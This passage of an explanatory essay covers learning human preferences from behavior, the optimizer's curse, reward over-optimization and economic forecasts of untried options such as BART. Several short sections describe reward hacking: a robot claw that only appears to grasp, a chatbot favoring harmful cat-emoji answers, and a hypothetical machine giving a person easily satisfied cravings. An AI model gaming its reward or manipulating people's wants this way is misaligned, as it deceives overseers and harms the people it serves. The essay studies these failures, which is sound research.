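The learner has complete information about the person's policy and environment, and its task is to split the policy into a planner p and a reward function R. The theorem is that any reward function can be R, because some planner will turn it into the observed policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces what the person actually does.

The ambiguity in the previous section arose even for people who choose perfectly, and an experimenter could reduce it by observing them in more environments. That doesn't help separate wants from mistakes, because here the learner already knows what the person would do in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever a machine does, some reward function fits the person's behavior and makes the machine's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

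They describe three *degenerate* pairs, which fit the behavior perfectly but explain nothing, and a fourth pair that reverses a sensible explanation. The table applies them to Maria.

| Planner | Reward | What Maria would be like | What would make the split town good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and produces her behavior | 0 for everything | She wants nothing | Nothing, since all plans are equal |
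| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does | Maria acting there as anyone would predict |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always does it | Somebody stopping her from acting that way |
| A sensible planner, run backward | A sensible reward with the sign changed | She wants the opposite of what she seems to want | Long trips, high rents and misery |

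All four predict every row of Christiano's table correctly.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists often meet absurd explanations like these, and they usually prefer the simplest theory that fits, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They make the surprising claim that the degenerate pairs do very well by this measure.

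Suppose the shortest program for Maria's policy is a million characters long. Any pair that explains her behavior becomes a program for that policy once we add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. If that instruction takes 100 characters, no such pair can be shorter than 999,900 characters. We can also build each degenerate pair by adding a few instructions to the policy, such as "give 1 point for whatever this program does". If those take 100 characters, the degenerate pairs are at most 1,000,100 characters long. So even the best sensible pair could be only 200 characters shorter than the degenerate ones. Reversing a sensible pair also adds almost no length, because it takes only two minus signs.

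This part of the argument is a proof, but it holds only for programming languages in which the extra instructions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann call such languages "reasonable". One could invent a language in which the sensible account of Maria is a single character and all the others are very long. Which languages count as reasonable is an open problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is noticeably longer than the degenerate ones. They support this with evidence about how people judge rationality. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wants and biases would have to include the size of each such effect. People also disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians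 explain the same behavior in systematically different ways, and people asked about a famous puzzle in decision theory sometimes changed their minds about the rational answer after hearing an argument. Philosophers have looked for a simple rule for thousands of years without finding one.

The conjecture is the weakest part of the paper. An account of Maria's wants and biases may be very long and still be the shortest way to produce her behavior, because her behavior is complicated too. The conjecture's reasoning would also seem to threaten physics. A "law" that merely lists everything that ever happened could explain the history of the universe, but physicists can reject it because the real laws are presumably much shorter. If a sensible account of Maria were likewise the shortest program for her policy, the degenerate pairs would have to contain it plus a few extra lines, so simplicity would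 favor the sensible account, but only slightly.

This reply is weaker against the reversed pair. Engineers often write programs with costs to avoid instead of rewards to seek. A program in which Maria always takes the action with the lowest number describes a sensible person if the numbers are costs and a perverse one if they are rewards, and it is the same length either way. To rule out the perverse reading, we also have to assume that people tend to get what they want more often than what they don't.

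### Assumptions that people share

A *normative assumption* is an assumption about what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake, such as the assumption that people tend to pursue what they want. Behavior alone cannot supply such assumptions. Yet we judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and our judgments often agree. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we must share assumptions we didn't learn from observing behavior alone, and that researchers could give these to a learner.

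*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic answer to how many assumptions a learner would need. In the optimistic one, researchers label a few examples, such as a case of bias from irrelevant numbers, and add general facts, such as that people are at least weakly rational. From these the learner works out roughly what a preference is, and can then use everything people have written about preferences. Language models are one possible source of this knowledge. One of Armstrong's sample labels is that people often don't think of courses of action they have never seen. A learner with this label would not conclude that the townspeople had considered a split day and rejected it.

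On the pessimistic view, biases and preferences are too tangled for a few labeled examples to separate. Armstrong thinks the effect of irrelevant numbers on prices is formally very close to a taste and quite unlike hindsight bias. The brain also reuses its parts, as when moral feelings about purity draw on disgust. A system trained on a few labeled examples would therefore form categories that match ours on those examples but make large errors elsewhere. Adding psychology papers wouldn't correct it, because without a concept of preference, it would treat the papers as more behavior to predict.

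The economists Köszegi and Rabin (2008) offer a practical version of the optimistic answer in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*. They point out that even standard economics depends on assumptions that no choice can test. A consistent person might choose cake over a painful death every time she has the choice, yet be happier if someone imposed the death on her without asking. Economists ignore this possibility because it is silly. Köszegi and Rabin want to treat mistakes the same way, by making mild assumptions that let behavior reveal both the mistake and the preference.

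They imagine offering someone a bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads gives her a 55 percent chance of winning a dollar, while a correct bet on tails gives her only a 45 percent chance. After seeing six heads in a row, she bets on tails. We could say that she enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. But if we assume that she likes money equally well however the coin lands, she must falsely believe that tails is "due". Now suppose that after six heads she asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. Since she thinks tails is more likely, we can infer that she prefers blueberries, which we couldn't do without a theory of her mistake.

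The method works because the true odds of the coin are known, so the economist can compare the person's beliefs with them. The method could reveal that residents of the town overestimate how long their trips to work would take. It wouldn't show whether their dread of losing a shared day is a mistake, because no measurement gives the correct amount of dread. Köszegi and Rabin add that a good theory will often need assumptions about when people *don't* make mistakes, since choices made then reveal preferences most directly.

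Making a bad explanation improbable may not be enough to stop a strong optimizer from acting on it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a policy includes what people would do after manipulation, and that a machine might learn from the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine is 99 percent sure that only Maria's original wants count, and leaves a 1 percent chance that any new wants it gives her would count instead. If it leaves her alone, she gets 10 points. If it gives her a craving that is very easy to satisfy, she gets 100 points if the craving counts and 9.5 if only her original wants do. The expected score for interfering is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, so the machine interferes. Such a machine would look for the cravings that make this expected score high.

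### When nobody has had a second chance

People correct many of their mistakes by living with the results. Someone in the town who took a night job for the money and hated it could quit after three months, and the ten years of records would show both decisions. An observer who gives more weight to the choices people make after trying something is making a normative assumption, but most of us would accept it. Steinhardt and Evans mention a similar idea, that people's choices tend to fit their true values better after long thought, expert advice or a trial period.

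This gives an observer some of the circumstances that Köszegi and Rabin need. The records contain many cases of people choosing again about options they already know, so a false belief about night work will often show up as a resignation. But experience doesn't correct every mistake. Bob has smoked for years, and Alice may have put off work since she was at school.

The records contain no second choices about an unprecedented option. Nobody has moved into the split town and out again, so experience hasn't corrected whatever false beliefs people have about evenings under bright street lamps. Even a perfect prediction of their first reaction would reflect those beliefs. Shared assumptions also help less here. People largely agree about what counts as a mistake in drinking or borrowing money because they have watched such choices turn out badly, but they have never seen anyone regret giving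 up a shared day. If Armstrong's pessimistic answer is right, a learner would also make its worst errors about unprecedented options, because nobody could give it labeled examples.

Christiano's table would include the missing experience, since one row shows what Maria would do after five years in the split town. Suppose she would vote to keep the town split. She might vote that way because the plan suits her, or because she has lost touch with everyone who would have given her a reason to leave. To count the vote as her verdict, the observer has to assume that the five years improved her judgment and didn't just change what she wants.

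## Why strong search reaches unfamiliar options

Gaps in the evidence do harm mainly when a planning system goes beyond plans like those people have already tried. A system that searches widely probably will, partly because most possible plans are new. Suppose a plan for the town consists of twenty yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to build a tram line or let shops open at night. These allow more than a million combinations, and the town could hardly have tried more than a few dozen in ten years.

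The other reason is that the system picks the plan with the highest score. A plan can score highly because it is good or because the system has overrated it. The system tends to make its largest mistakes where it has the least evidence, so a search for high scores also tends to find unfamiliar plans that the system has overrated.

### A thousand plans

Decision analysts call this effect the *optimizer's curse*. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, sometimes by a lot. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates each with an error whose standard deviation (spread) is 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero, even though each estimate was right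 on average.

Suppose a planning system scores 1,000 plans for the town. The plans' true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a spread of 1. The system has a fair amount of information about 900 familiar plans, and its errors on them have a spread of 0.5. It has little information about the other 100, so its errors on those have a spread of 3. The errors are independent and average zero, so the system has no general bias toward unfamiliar plans.

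A plan's score is its true value plus the error, so scores vary more than true values do. The spread of the scores is √(1 + 0.5²), or about 1.1, for familiar plans, and √(1 + 3²), or about 3.2, for unfamiliar ones. The best of 900 draws from a bell curve lies about 3.2 spreads above the average, and the best of 100 lies about 2.5 above. True value makes up, on average, 1/(1 + e²) of a high score when the error has a spread of e.

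| | 900 familiar plans | 100 unfamiliar plans |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the errors | 0.5 | 3 |
| Score of the best-scoring plan, on average | 3.6 | 7.9 |
| Part of that score that reflects true value | 80% | 10% |
| True value of that plan, on average | 2.9 | 0.8 |

The system will almost always pick an unfamiliar plan, though only a tenth of the plans are unfamiliar. It predicts a value of 7.9, but the town gets 0.8 when it could have had 2.9.

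A plan worth 0.8 is still better than the average plan, so in this example the search wastes an opportunity without making anyone worse off. The result is worse if unfamiliar plans tend to be bad, as they may well be in a town whose parts have adapted to each other over decades. Suppose their true values average −2 and the system doesn't know this. The unfamiliar plan with the highest score then scores about 5.9, which is usually still enough to win, but its true value is about −1.2.

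### When the effect is weak

The harm is small when the system searches few plans. If it scores only nine familiar plans and one unfamiliar one, it picks the unfamiliar plan about three times in ten. On average, it does about 0.3 worse than a system that ignores unfamiliar plans, compared with about 2.1 worse when it scores the full thousand.

The effect also shrinks when the errors are small compared with the real differences between plans. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, report simulations in which people's disappointment fell as the true values moved further apart. If the errors on unfamiliar plans had a spread of 0.5 like the rest, the winner would still score about 0.7 too high, but it would be the right plan to pick given the scores. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an identical error for every plan does no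 harm, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

A system can also correct its scores before choosing. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods for this. In this example, that means multiplying each familiar score by 0.8 and each unfamiliar score by 0.1, so the best familiar plan wins by 2.9 to 0.8. But the correction requires information about which plans are unfamiliar and how large the system's errors on them are. If the system uses an error spread of 0.5 for every plan, it multiplies every score by 0.8, and the unfamiliar plan wins by 6.3 to 2.9.

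Small average errors are not enough either. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies learned rewards that are accurate on the training data but lead to bad behavior when optimized. Suppose there are a hundred bad plans, and each leads to situations that none of the others lead to. However researchers distribute the training data, at least one plan's situations must make up no more than 1 percent of it. A learned reward could be as wrong as possible about those situations and still have an average error of no more than 1 percent of the maximum. An optimizer using this reward could then choose the bad plan.

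Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper illustrates this with a chatbot. Its trainers reward it for refusing dangerous requests, but their data contain almost no harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space. The learned reward could wrongly favor such answers, and the chatbot could learn to give them. The theorem concerns the worst case, and Fluri notes that deep learning often does better. Researchers don't yet know how many of the failures they see in practice have this cause.

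### What happens when machines optimize learned rewards

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an early experiment in which people compared pairs of short video clips and a program inferred a reward from their answers. The program was supposed to learn to grasp an object with a robot claw. Instead, it learned to put the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

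In 2023 Leo Gao and colleagues measured over-optimization in language models. They used a fixed reward model in place of human judges and trained a second model, the proxy, on its preferences. They then optimized a language model against the proxy and used the fixed model to measure the true reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, recount that true reward at first rose roughly with the square root of the language model's distance from its starting point. Beyond some distance, it stalled or fell.

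Aouad and colleagues wanted to know how much more data would help. Their judge was a model with 70 billion parameters, which supplied up to 300,000 comparisons to proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the gain in true reward grows roughly like

√min(K, log M)

where K measures how far optimization moves the language model and M is the number of comparisons. This formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their results. Picking the best of n answers moves the model by roughly log n, so the number of answers worth searching grows about in step with the number of comparisons. The gain grows far more slowly. Doubling it could mean going from 100 comparisons to 100 million, because log M has to become four times as large.

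Their theory is close to the example of the thousand plans, since it describes choosing the best of many bell-curve values from limited data. The proof assumes that the answers' values are independent. The learner's best guess about an answer that appears in no comparison is therefore that it is average, so no method can select a good one except by luck. But plans for a town share features, and so do real answers, so a comparison between two of them can give evidence about a third. How much evidence it gives depends on what the learner assumes about those features.

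Scores can also rise as quality falls when the reward comes from a written checklist instead of people's choices or comparisons. In an experiment from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model's true score on hard medical questions peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 of training, then fell while the proxy score climbed to 72 percent. For rewards learned from people, retraining on fresh feedback slows this kind of decline, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that the gains shrink with each round.

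The learned reward's scores don't show where it is wrong. If a system uses a learned reward to pick the best of 99 answers, its choice will score higher on that reward than a fresh answer 99 percent of the time, whether or not the choice is good. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) gives the formula behind this figure and shows that the loss in true reward can grow as the system considers more answers.

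A real improvement in performance can hide the problem. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Its reward came from Robometer, a learned model that scores camera images of the robot's attempts. Before training, the robot succeeded 17.2 percent of the time and opened the upper drawer instead 14.1 percent of the time. Training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the researchers instead rewarded the robot for completing the task, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6, an increase within the margin of error. On a physical robot arm, wrong-drawer failures occurred in 24.2 percent of trials after training with Robometer, compared with 8.3 percent before.

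Most failed attempts accomplish little, and Robometer gives them low scores. But opening the wrong drawer looks like progress, so it scored higher than most of the attempts it could replace, and training made it more common. A standard check, which compares a random success with a random failure, would have missed this because Robometer scored the success higher 85 percent of the time. When the failure was a wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54 percent of the time.

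Luo and colleagues then used this explanation to predict which of three cube arrangements would cause trouble in a stacking task. In the arrangement they picked, training raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20 to 69 percent. The other two showed no such rise.

The robot was already opening the wrong drawer in about one attempt in seven before any training. So over-optimization can happen with familiar options, and requires only a mistake that raises the score. Novelty makes it worse because mistakes about new options are likely to be larger and nobody has had a chance to notice them.

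### Treating a missing feature as unknown

A system might avoid these failures by noticing when a plan is unfamiliar and holding back. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives a method for doing this when an engineer has written the reward function by hand. In the paper's example, an engineer expects a robot to drive over dirt and grass, and writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while staying off the grass. The robot later comes to lava, which the reward doesn't cover. If it follows the reward exactly as written, it will drive straight through.

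In inverse reward design, the robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the engineer wants. It assumes she probably picked a reward that leads to good behavior in the environment she had in mind. That environment had no lava, so a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have worked there just as well as one without. The robot therefore has no reason to think lava is harmless. The weight on lava cancels, just as k does in Maria's case, where k is how much she minds a plan that acts in her name without asking.

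If the robot simply maximized expected reward, its uncertainty about the reward function wouldn't change what it does, because the average of many possible reward functions is just another reward function. So it plans for the worst case instead. It samples reward functions that fit the evidence, finds each route's lowest score under any of them, and picks the route whose lowest score is highest.

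This rule can also settle the disagreement between the two engineers who gave Maria's assistant different priors. The new plan is worth 10 − k, and the familiar one is worth 3. The first engineer's prior allows k to be as high as 20, so in the worst case the new plan is worth −10. The second engineer's prior has no upper limit, but a sample of a hundred values would typically include one near 26, which makes the new plan worth −16. Both programs now choose the familiar plan.

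Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. The training map had only dirt, grass and the target, while 5 percent of each test map was lava. Robots that used the method drove into lava much less often than robots that optimized the reward as written, even when they had no lava detector and worked from fifty raw sensor readings. The task was much harder for all the robots when a classifier first labeled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labeled lava as a target. A town planner that had to describe the two populations as either "neighbors" or "strangers" might likewise miss what was new about them.

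*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) applies similar caution to training language models. Its method penalizes reward that comes from unusual features of an answer, where the learned reward is least certain.

Planning for the worst case requires a reference point because rewards have no natural zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the robot sets the value of one of two actions to zero, it will choose that action unless the other is better under every reward in the sample. On their maps, the best reference point was the average of what the robot would have encountered in training. For the town, the obvious reference point is life as it is now. This makes the system favor the status quo, and someone who can't afford the current rents might reasonably object.

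The method also avoids good surprises, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would stay away from a giant pot of gold. To see how much value this can lose, suppose only 10 of the thousand plans are familiar, with the same errors as before. A system that considers only familiar plans gets about 1.4 on average, and one that picks the highest score gets about 1.0, so the cautious system still does better. But the best of the 990 unfamiliar plans is worth about 3.2, and neither system is likely to find it. If someone could reduce the errors on the unfamiliar plans to 0.5, picking the highest score would get about 2.9.

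Reducing the errors requires better information about some of those plans. When people can make only a limited number of true judgments, the loss depends on which cases they judge before optimization starts, according to *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026).

### Signs of an edge case

A system can hold back from unfamiliar plans only if it can recognize them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, imagines a system with many learned *assessors*, each of which predicts one thing about a plan, such as whether it is honest or whether anyone will get hurt. He calls a situation where the system's preferences and concepts break down an *edge case*, and lists several possible signs of one. A single assessor may give a wide range of predictions, or different assessors' predictions may conflict in ways they didn't before. The system's estimate of a plan may swing between better and worse than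 expected as it considers different aspects, like a person who feels torn. Or its world model may settle on a description to which it assigns a very low probability, which suggests confusion.

Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a simple program could watch for such signs. He is less sure what the system should do when the program finds one. It could reject every plan with such a sign, but then it may end up doing nothing. Byrnes doesn't think doing nothing is dangerous in itself, unless the system is in control of something like a crashing airplane. He worries that programmers would reduce the system's caution until it became useful, and it isn't clear that the remaining caution would be enough.

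He also considers a system that wants to ask for clarification, which would let it use all its abilities to decide when and how to ask. But the desire to ask is also learned, so it too has to carry over to new cases, such as a drunk supervisor or a leading question.

Disagreement is also an unreliable sign, because models can agree simply because they started out the same. Suppose engineers train a hundred models of Maria's values and start each one at k = 0. Training on her choices never changes k, so all hundred models will agree that accepting invitations in her name does her no harm, and the alarm won't go off. If the engineers had started the models at different values of k, the models would have disagreed, so the alarm depends partly on how the engineers set them up.

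Benjamin Plaut, who studies how AI systems should act in unfamiliar situations, and his colleagues found that such situations can be hard to detect. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the goal is to get a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand wall, so a program couldn't tell whether to aim for the coin or the wall. In the test the coin could be elsewhere, so the coin and the wall were familiar but their arrangement was new. The program was supposed to ask for help when it faced a situation it couldn't handle. Sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did poorly. A simple rule of asking for help after spending a while on a level without solving it worked better.

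That rule wouldn't help with the split town, because a planner that has found an overrated plan isn't stuck. By its own measure, the search has gone very well. Armstrong suggests watching instead for a goal that suddenly becomes very easy to achieve, since the system may then have the wrong goal. In the example of the thousand plans, a score of 7.9 should look suspicious because true values rarely exceed 3 or 4.

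Other results from Plaut and his colleagues are more encouraging about the risk of paralysis. They proved that, in a certain class of problems, a learner can avoid catastrophic errors by asking a mentor for help, while its performance approaches the mentor's and it asks less and less often. In an experiment, they gave language-model agents the option to quit a task and told them to do so if they couldn't rule out bad consequences. This raised the agents' safety by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered their helpfulness by only 0.03.

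These results suggest that an optimizer can be cautious without losing much if most of its work is familiar or if somebody knows the right answer. An optimizer that mostly finds unfamiliar plans would have to stop much more often. The split town may have no mentor who knows the right answer, and it is also unclear how far anyone could trust the residents' answers.

### Which novelties matter

In 2026 Armstrong proposed a research program on *value generalization*, which means correctly extending human values to situations that neither people nor machines have seen. The system would first recognize that a situation is new in a way that could affect values. In the split town, it might notice the loss of the shared day and ignore the new bus timetable. It would then select the relevant concepts, which here might be friendship, loneliness and sleep. Finally, it would extend the values to the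 new situation, for example by working out what friendship requires when one friend goes to bed as the other gets up. Armstrong expects early versions to stop and ask a person a good question, and later ones to need less help.

Armstrong argues that extending values is harder than extending scientific knowledge. Scientists could drop vitalism, the idea that living things contain a special force, when it stopped being useful, but a system meant to prevent suffering has to keep that concept and work out what it covers when the system's picture of the world changes. Armstrong also thinks that unlimited observation could in principle reveal how the world works, but that observation alone doesn't settle the moral choices involved in extending values. He calls the first results promising, but says the best way to find out whether value generalization is a single problem is to try to solve it.

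The later steps depend on the first, and Armstrong points out that situations are always new in some way. The split town would have no shared day, but it would also have new timetables, street lamps and paint on the buses. A detector that only counted new features would give the paint as much weight as the loss of the shared day. It could also miss a change that matters, since an invitation that software accepted looks the same in Maria's calendar as one she accepted herself. To do better, the detector has to treat some differences as more important than others, which already requires some knowledge of what people value.

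But most of us would guess that it matters who else is awake when we are, and that the color of the lamp posts matters much less, even without knowing whether the residents would hate the split day or enjoy it. A system with only this information could still identify which changes require care, so it doesn't need to predict whether people would like them.

Luo and colleagues' fix for their robot relied on this kind of knowledge. They edited the images to put every object the instruction hadn't named back in its original place, then had Robometer score the attempt again. After the robot was trained on these new scores, wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points, and success rose by 14.1. Nobody had to label attempts as good or bad, but the researchers had to know that moving the other objects shouldn't earn reward.

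Records of behavior can supply some of this knowledge for features that have varied. If people pay more to live near their friends but not to live near green lamp posts, a system can infer that they value company and are indifferent to the color of lamp posts. If a feature has never varied, the system has to judge whether it matters by comparing it with features that have. The shared day resembles living near friends because both make it easier to see people, but it also resembles a bus timetable because both concern when things happen, and the records don't show which resemblance matters.

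For very large plans, a cruder test may be enough, such as counting how many things a plan changes that have never varied before. Suppose that one in a hundred of those things matters a great deal to people, and that we don't know which. A plan that changes 200 of them has an 87 percent chance of changing at least one that matters, if the chances are independent. So a system could have good reason not to split the town, even without knowing what people value about it. Counting doesn't help with small plans. Painting the buses a new color and accepting invitations in Maria's name each change one thing, so a system that only counted changes would treat them alike.

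## What a rich model of the world adds

Supporters of rich world models argue that most of the split town's consequences are familiar, even though the town looks very strange if we count its new features. If so, a learner could judge the plan without having seen anyone accept or refuse it, as long as it knew how the plan would affect people and how people weigh such effects.

In 1966 the economist Kelvin Lancaster argued that people value the characteristics of goods rather than the goods themselves. They judge a car, for example, by its speed, comfort, safety and expense. On this theory, a new car is a new combination of familiar characteristics, and people's past choices show how much they value each one. We could treat a plan for a town the same way.

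The system first predicts what would happen under the plan, then describes that outcome by features that people have chosen among, and finally applies the weights it learned from those choices.

Each step can go wrong. A model trained on towns with one day may be wrong about whether shopkeepers would open twice. The description may omit something important, or treat two things as alike when people don't. And a weight may change with circumstances, since saving 25 minutes may be worth less to someone who has nowhere to go at four in the morning.

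An observer with a rich model can still learn much more than the town's own records would allow. In those records, the extra $600 a month for night work compensates workers for both the dark and the isolation. In the far north of Norway, the sun stays down for weeks in winter for everyone at once, so people there have the dark without the isolation. Their rents, wages and moves could help the observer divide the $600 between the two, after accounting for the people who hate the dark and have probably left.

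### A railway nobody had ridden

The best-known test of this reasoning concerns Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), an electric railway around San Francisco that was still under construction in the early 1970s. Planners expected it to carry about 15 percent of trips to work. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, recalls that this figure was loosely based on a *gravity model*, in which traffic between two districts grows with their size and shrinks with the travel time between them. Such a model is of little use for predicting demand for a kind of transport that doesn't exist yet.

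Daniel McFadden, an economist at Berkeley, proposed to predict the choices of individual travelers instead. His team surveyed people before the trains ran and interviewed them again in 1975. The team predicted that BART would carry 6.3 percent of trips to work, and it carried 6.2 percent.

The method follows the three steps closely. *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (Train 1977) describes a model fitted to data on 771 workers who drove alone, shared a car or took the bus. The model describes each way of traveling by features such as its cost relative to the worker's wage and the minutes spent riding, walking and waiting. The noisy-choice formula, extended to more than two options, then turns these numbers into the probability that a worker chooses each one. A minute of walking put people off as much as 2.7 minutes of riding a bus, and cutting ten minutes of walking a day roughly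 doubled the odds that someone would choose that way of traveling. To forecast BART, the researchers worked out what each trip would involve and applied the weights they had already estimated.

Train's comparison of the forecast with what people did is much less flattering than McFadden's.

| Way of getting to work | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% |
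| Sharing a car | 21.0% | 21.6% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% |
| BART, reached by car | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| BART, reached by bus | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% |

In total, the model predicted a 12.3 percent share for BART, when the actual share was 6.8 percent. Almost all of the error comes from overestimating how many people would walk to the station. The model predicted about 48 in a sample of some 635 workers, but only four did.

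Train then removed those four people, dropped walking to BART from everyone's options, and compared the rest again. The model predicted 6.3 percent for BART, and the true figure was 6.2. All eight percentages that McFadden reports, for BART, buses, shared cars and driving alone, match this reduced comparison to one decimal place. So the famous result appears to leave out the one option that the model got badly wrong, and nobody could have known to leave it out before the trains ran. McFadden doesn't mention the omission, but he does say his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons", because they had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport.

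### Which step failed

The causes Train found fit the three steps rather well. One problem was in how the researchers predicted consequences. They took their walking times from a simulation of the bus network that planners expected for 1980. They removed the bus lines that didn't exist yet but forgot to lengthen the walks, so the average walk to the bus was 1.78 times as long in the earlier data as in the later data, although the network had hardly changed. This probably explains why the model still predicted too many bus riders after Train removed the walkers to BART. It doesn't explain the missing walkers, since planners knew fairly well where the stations would be.

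Train attributes those errors to how the model described the options. His model contains a constant for each way of traveling, which covers everything the list of features leaves out, such as comfort or the fear of crime. BART had no constant yet because nobody had chosen or refused it, so the researchers had to decide which old option each new one resembled. They gave walking to BART the same constant as walking to a bus. When Train fitted the model again to data from after the opening, the constant for walking to BART was significantly lower. Something about that option put people off, but the model couldn't be used to identify it.

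Train wondered whether people might mind a minute's walk to BART more than a minute's walk to a bus, since many BART stations stood among parking lots. He found no significant difference for walking, waiting or riding. People seem to have given minutes on the new railway much the same weight as they had given minutes on the bus. He called his conclusions tentative because the team was still preparing better data on walking times.

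Train also notes that if a new option has an important attribute that none of the old ones had, the old data can't show how much people value that attribute. He ran into this problem, which is the same as that of the weight k in Maria's case, while trying to explain a bad forecast.

A description can also mislead by counting the same thing twice. Suppose half the people in a town drive to work and half take a blue bus, and then the bus company paints half its buses red. The formula that McFadden and Train used keeps the ratio of drivers to blue-bus riders fixed, whatever other options are available. It also gives the red and blue buses the same chance of being chosen, because their features are the same. So it predicts that a third of the people will choose each option, which means a sixth of the town would stop driving because some buses were repainted. But half the town would still drive,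 and the bus riders would divide between red and blue.

Economists can avoid the red-bus problem by grouping similar options, so that the model treats people as choosing between car and bus first and then picking a bus. Train tried two models of this kind on BART. The original model overestimated the use of public transport by 37 percent, and the two new ones overestimated it by 35 and 22 percent, so the red-bus problem caused at most part of the error. He also points out that the property responsible for the problem is useful. Because the formula doesn't account for what else is on offer, the researchers could add a railway to it without having seen anyone choose one.

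### A subsidy that works like a lower wage

Another success came from Mexico, which in the late 1990s began paying poor rural families to keep their children in school. The government chose at random which villages would start first, so economists could measure the effect. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006) tried to predict that effect using only data from households that had not yet received the money.

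None of these families had ever been offered a payment for sending a child to school, but their children could earn different wages, and those differences were enough to predict how families would respond to a payment. Take a family with an income of 1,000 pesos a month and a child who could earn 400. With a subsidy of 150, the family has 1,150 pesos if the child goes to school and 1,400 if the child works. A family with no subsidy, an income of 1,150 and a child who could earn 250 would have the same amount in each case. So a researcher can predict what the first family will do from what families like the second have already done.

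Todd and Wolpin's full model is much more complicated, since parents in it also decide whether to have more children. Its predictions were close to the experiment's results. Todd and Wolpin then used the model to look for a better program. They found that schooling would increase at a similar cost if the program dropped payments for the early grades, when nearly all children attend anyway, and raised payments for the later grades.

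The prediction assumes that families care only about the money. A family might instead take the payment as a sign that school is important, or resent the conditions attached. The forecast did well, which suggests that such effects were small in this case.

The economists James Heckman and Edward Vytlacil treat forecasts like this as a separate problem from measuring the effects of a policy that a government has already tried, and from predicting how that policy would work on other people or in another place. To forecast the effects of a policy that nobody has tried, an economist needs a model that connects it to something that has varied. Todd and Wolpin could use wages for this. In the split town, an economist can use people's choices about rent to model the cut in rents, but the records contain nothing similar for the loss of the shared day.

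### Inferring goals from silent video

In all these cases, economists chose the features, and people answered questions about their trips or families. A machine that learns from silent video has to learn from the footage which things matter to the people in it.

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) presents a test of this ability based on experiments with infants. In one task, a colored shape moves around a grid and goes to the same one of two objects eight times, with that object always in roughly the same place. Then the two objects swap places. If the shape wants the object, it should follow it to the new place, and if it likes the place, it should go to the other object. The eight trials fit both explanations equally well, just as the town's records fit both people who mind the dark and people who mind the isolation.

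Gandhi and colleagues trained three neural networks on about 22,000 episodes of silent animation, with no text. The networks learned how shapes move much better than what shapes want. The test was which of two endings fit each network's predictions better. On the task with the swapped objects, the networks picked the right ending 26, 48 and 48 percent of the time, where guessing would score 50 percent. The lowest-scoring network had learned that the shape prefers a place, and the other two mostly predicted that the shape would go to whichever object was nearer. When a barrier moved and the shape could take either a direct route or its old detour, the networks predicted the direct route in 93 to 99 percent of cases.

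Infants responded to the swapped objects in the opposite way from the networks. In *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, Stojnic, Gandhi and colleagues showed the animations over Zoom to 58 eleven-month-olds and measured how long they looked. The infants looked longer when the shape went to the other object, which suggests that this surprised them. In all three networks, measured surprise was higher when the shape went to its usual object. The evidence from the infants is modest. The difference was barely significant on this task, and only one of the other five tasks showed a significant one. When the shape's usual object was walled in, the infants showed no clear expectation about where the shape would go. Stojnic and colleagues suggest that infants may treat a changed environment as a new one and stop applying what they had learned about the shape's goals.

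Since the eight trials fit both explanations, the infants seem to have expected in advance that agents care about objects. Programmers can supply such an expectation too. In 2022 Tan Zhi-Xuan, who also worked on *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, and other colleagues built a program with general assumptions about goals and how efficiently agents pursue them. They reported that it scored almost perfectly on most of the tasks. So silent video can be enough to infer a goal if the learner starts with the right assumptions, at least when the goal is one of two objects on the screen.

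### Learning goals through practice

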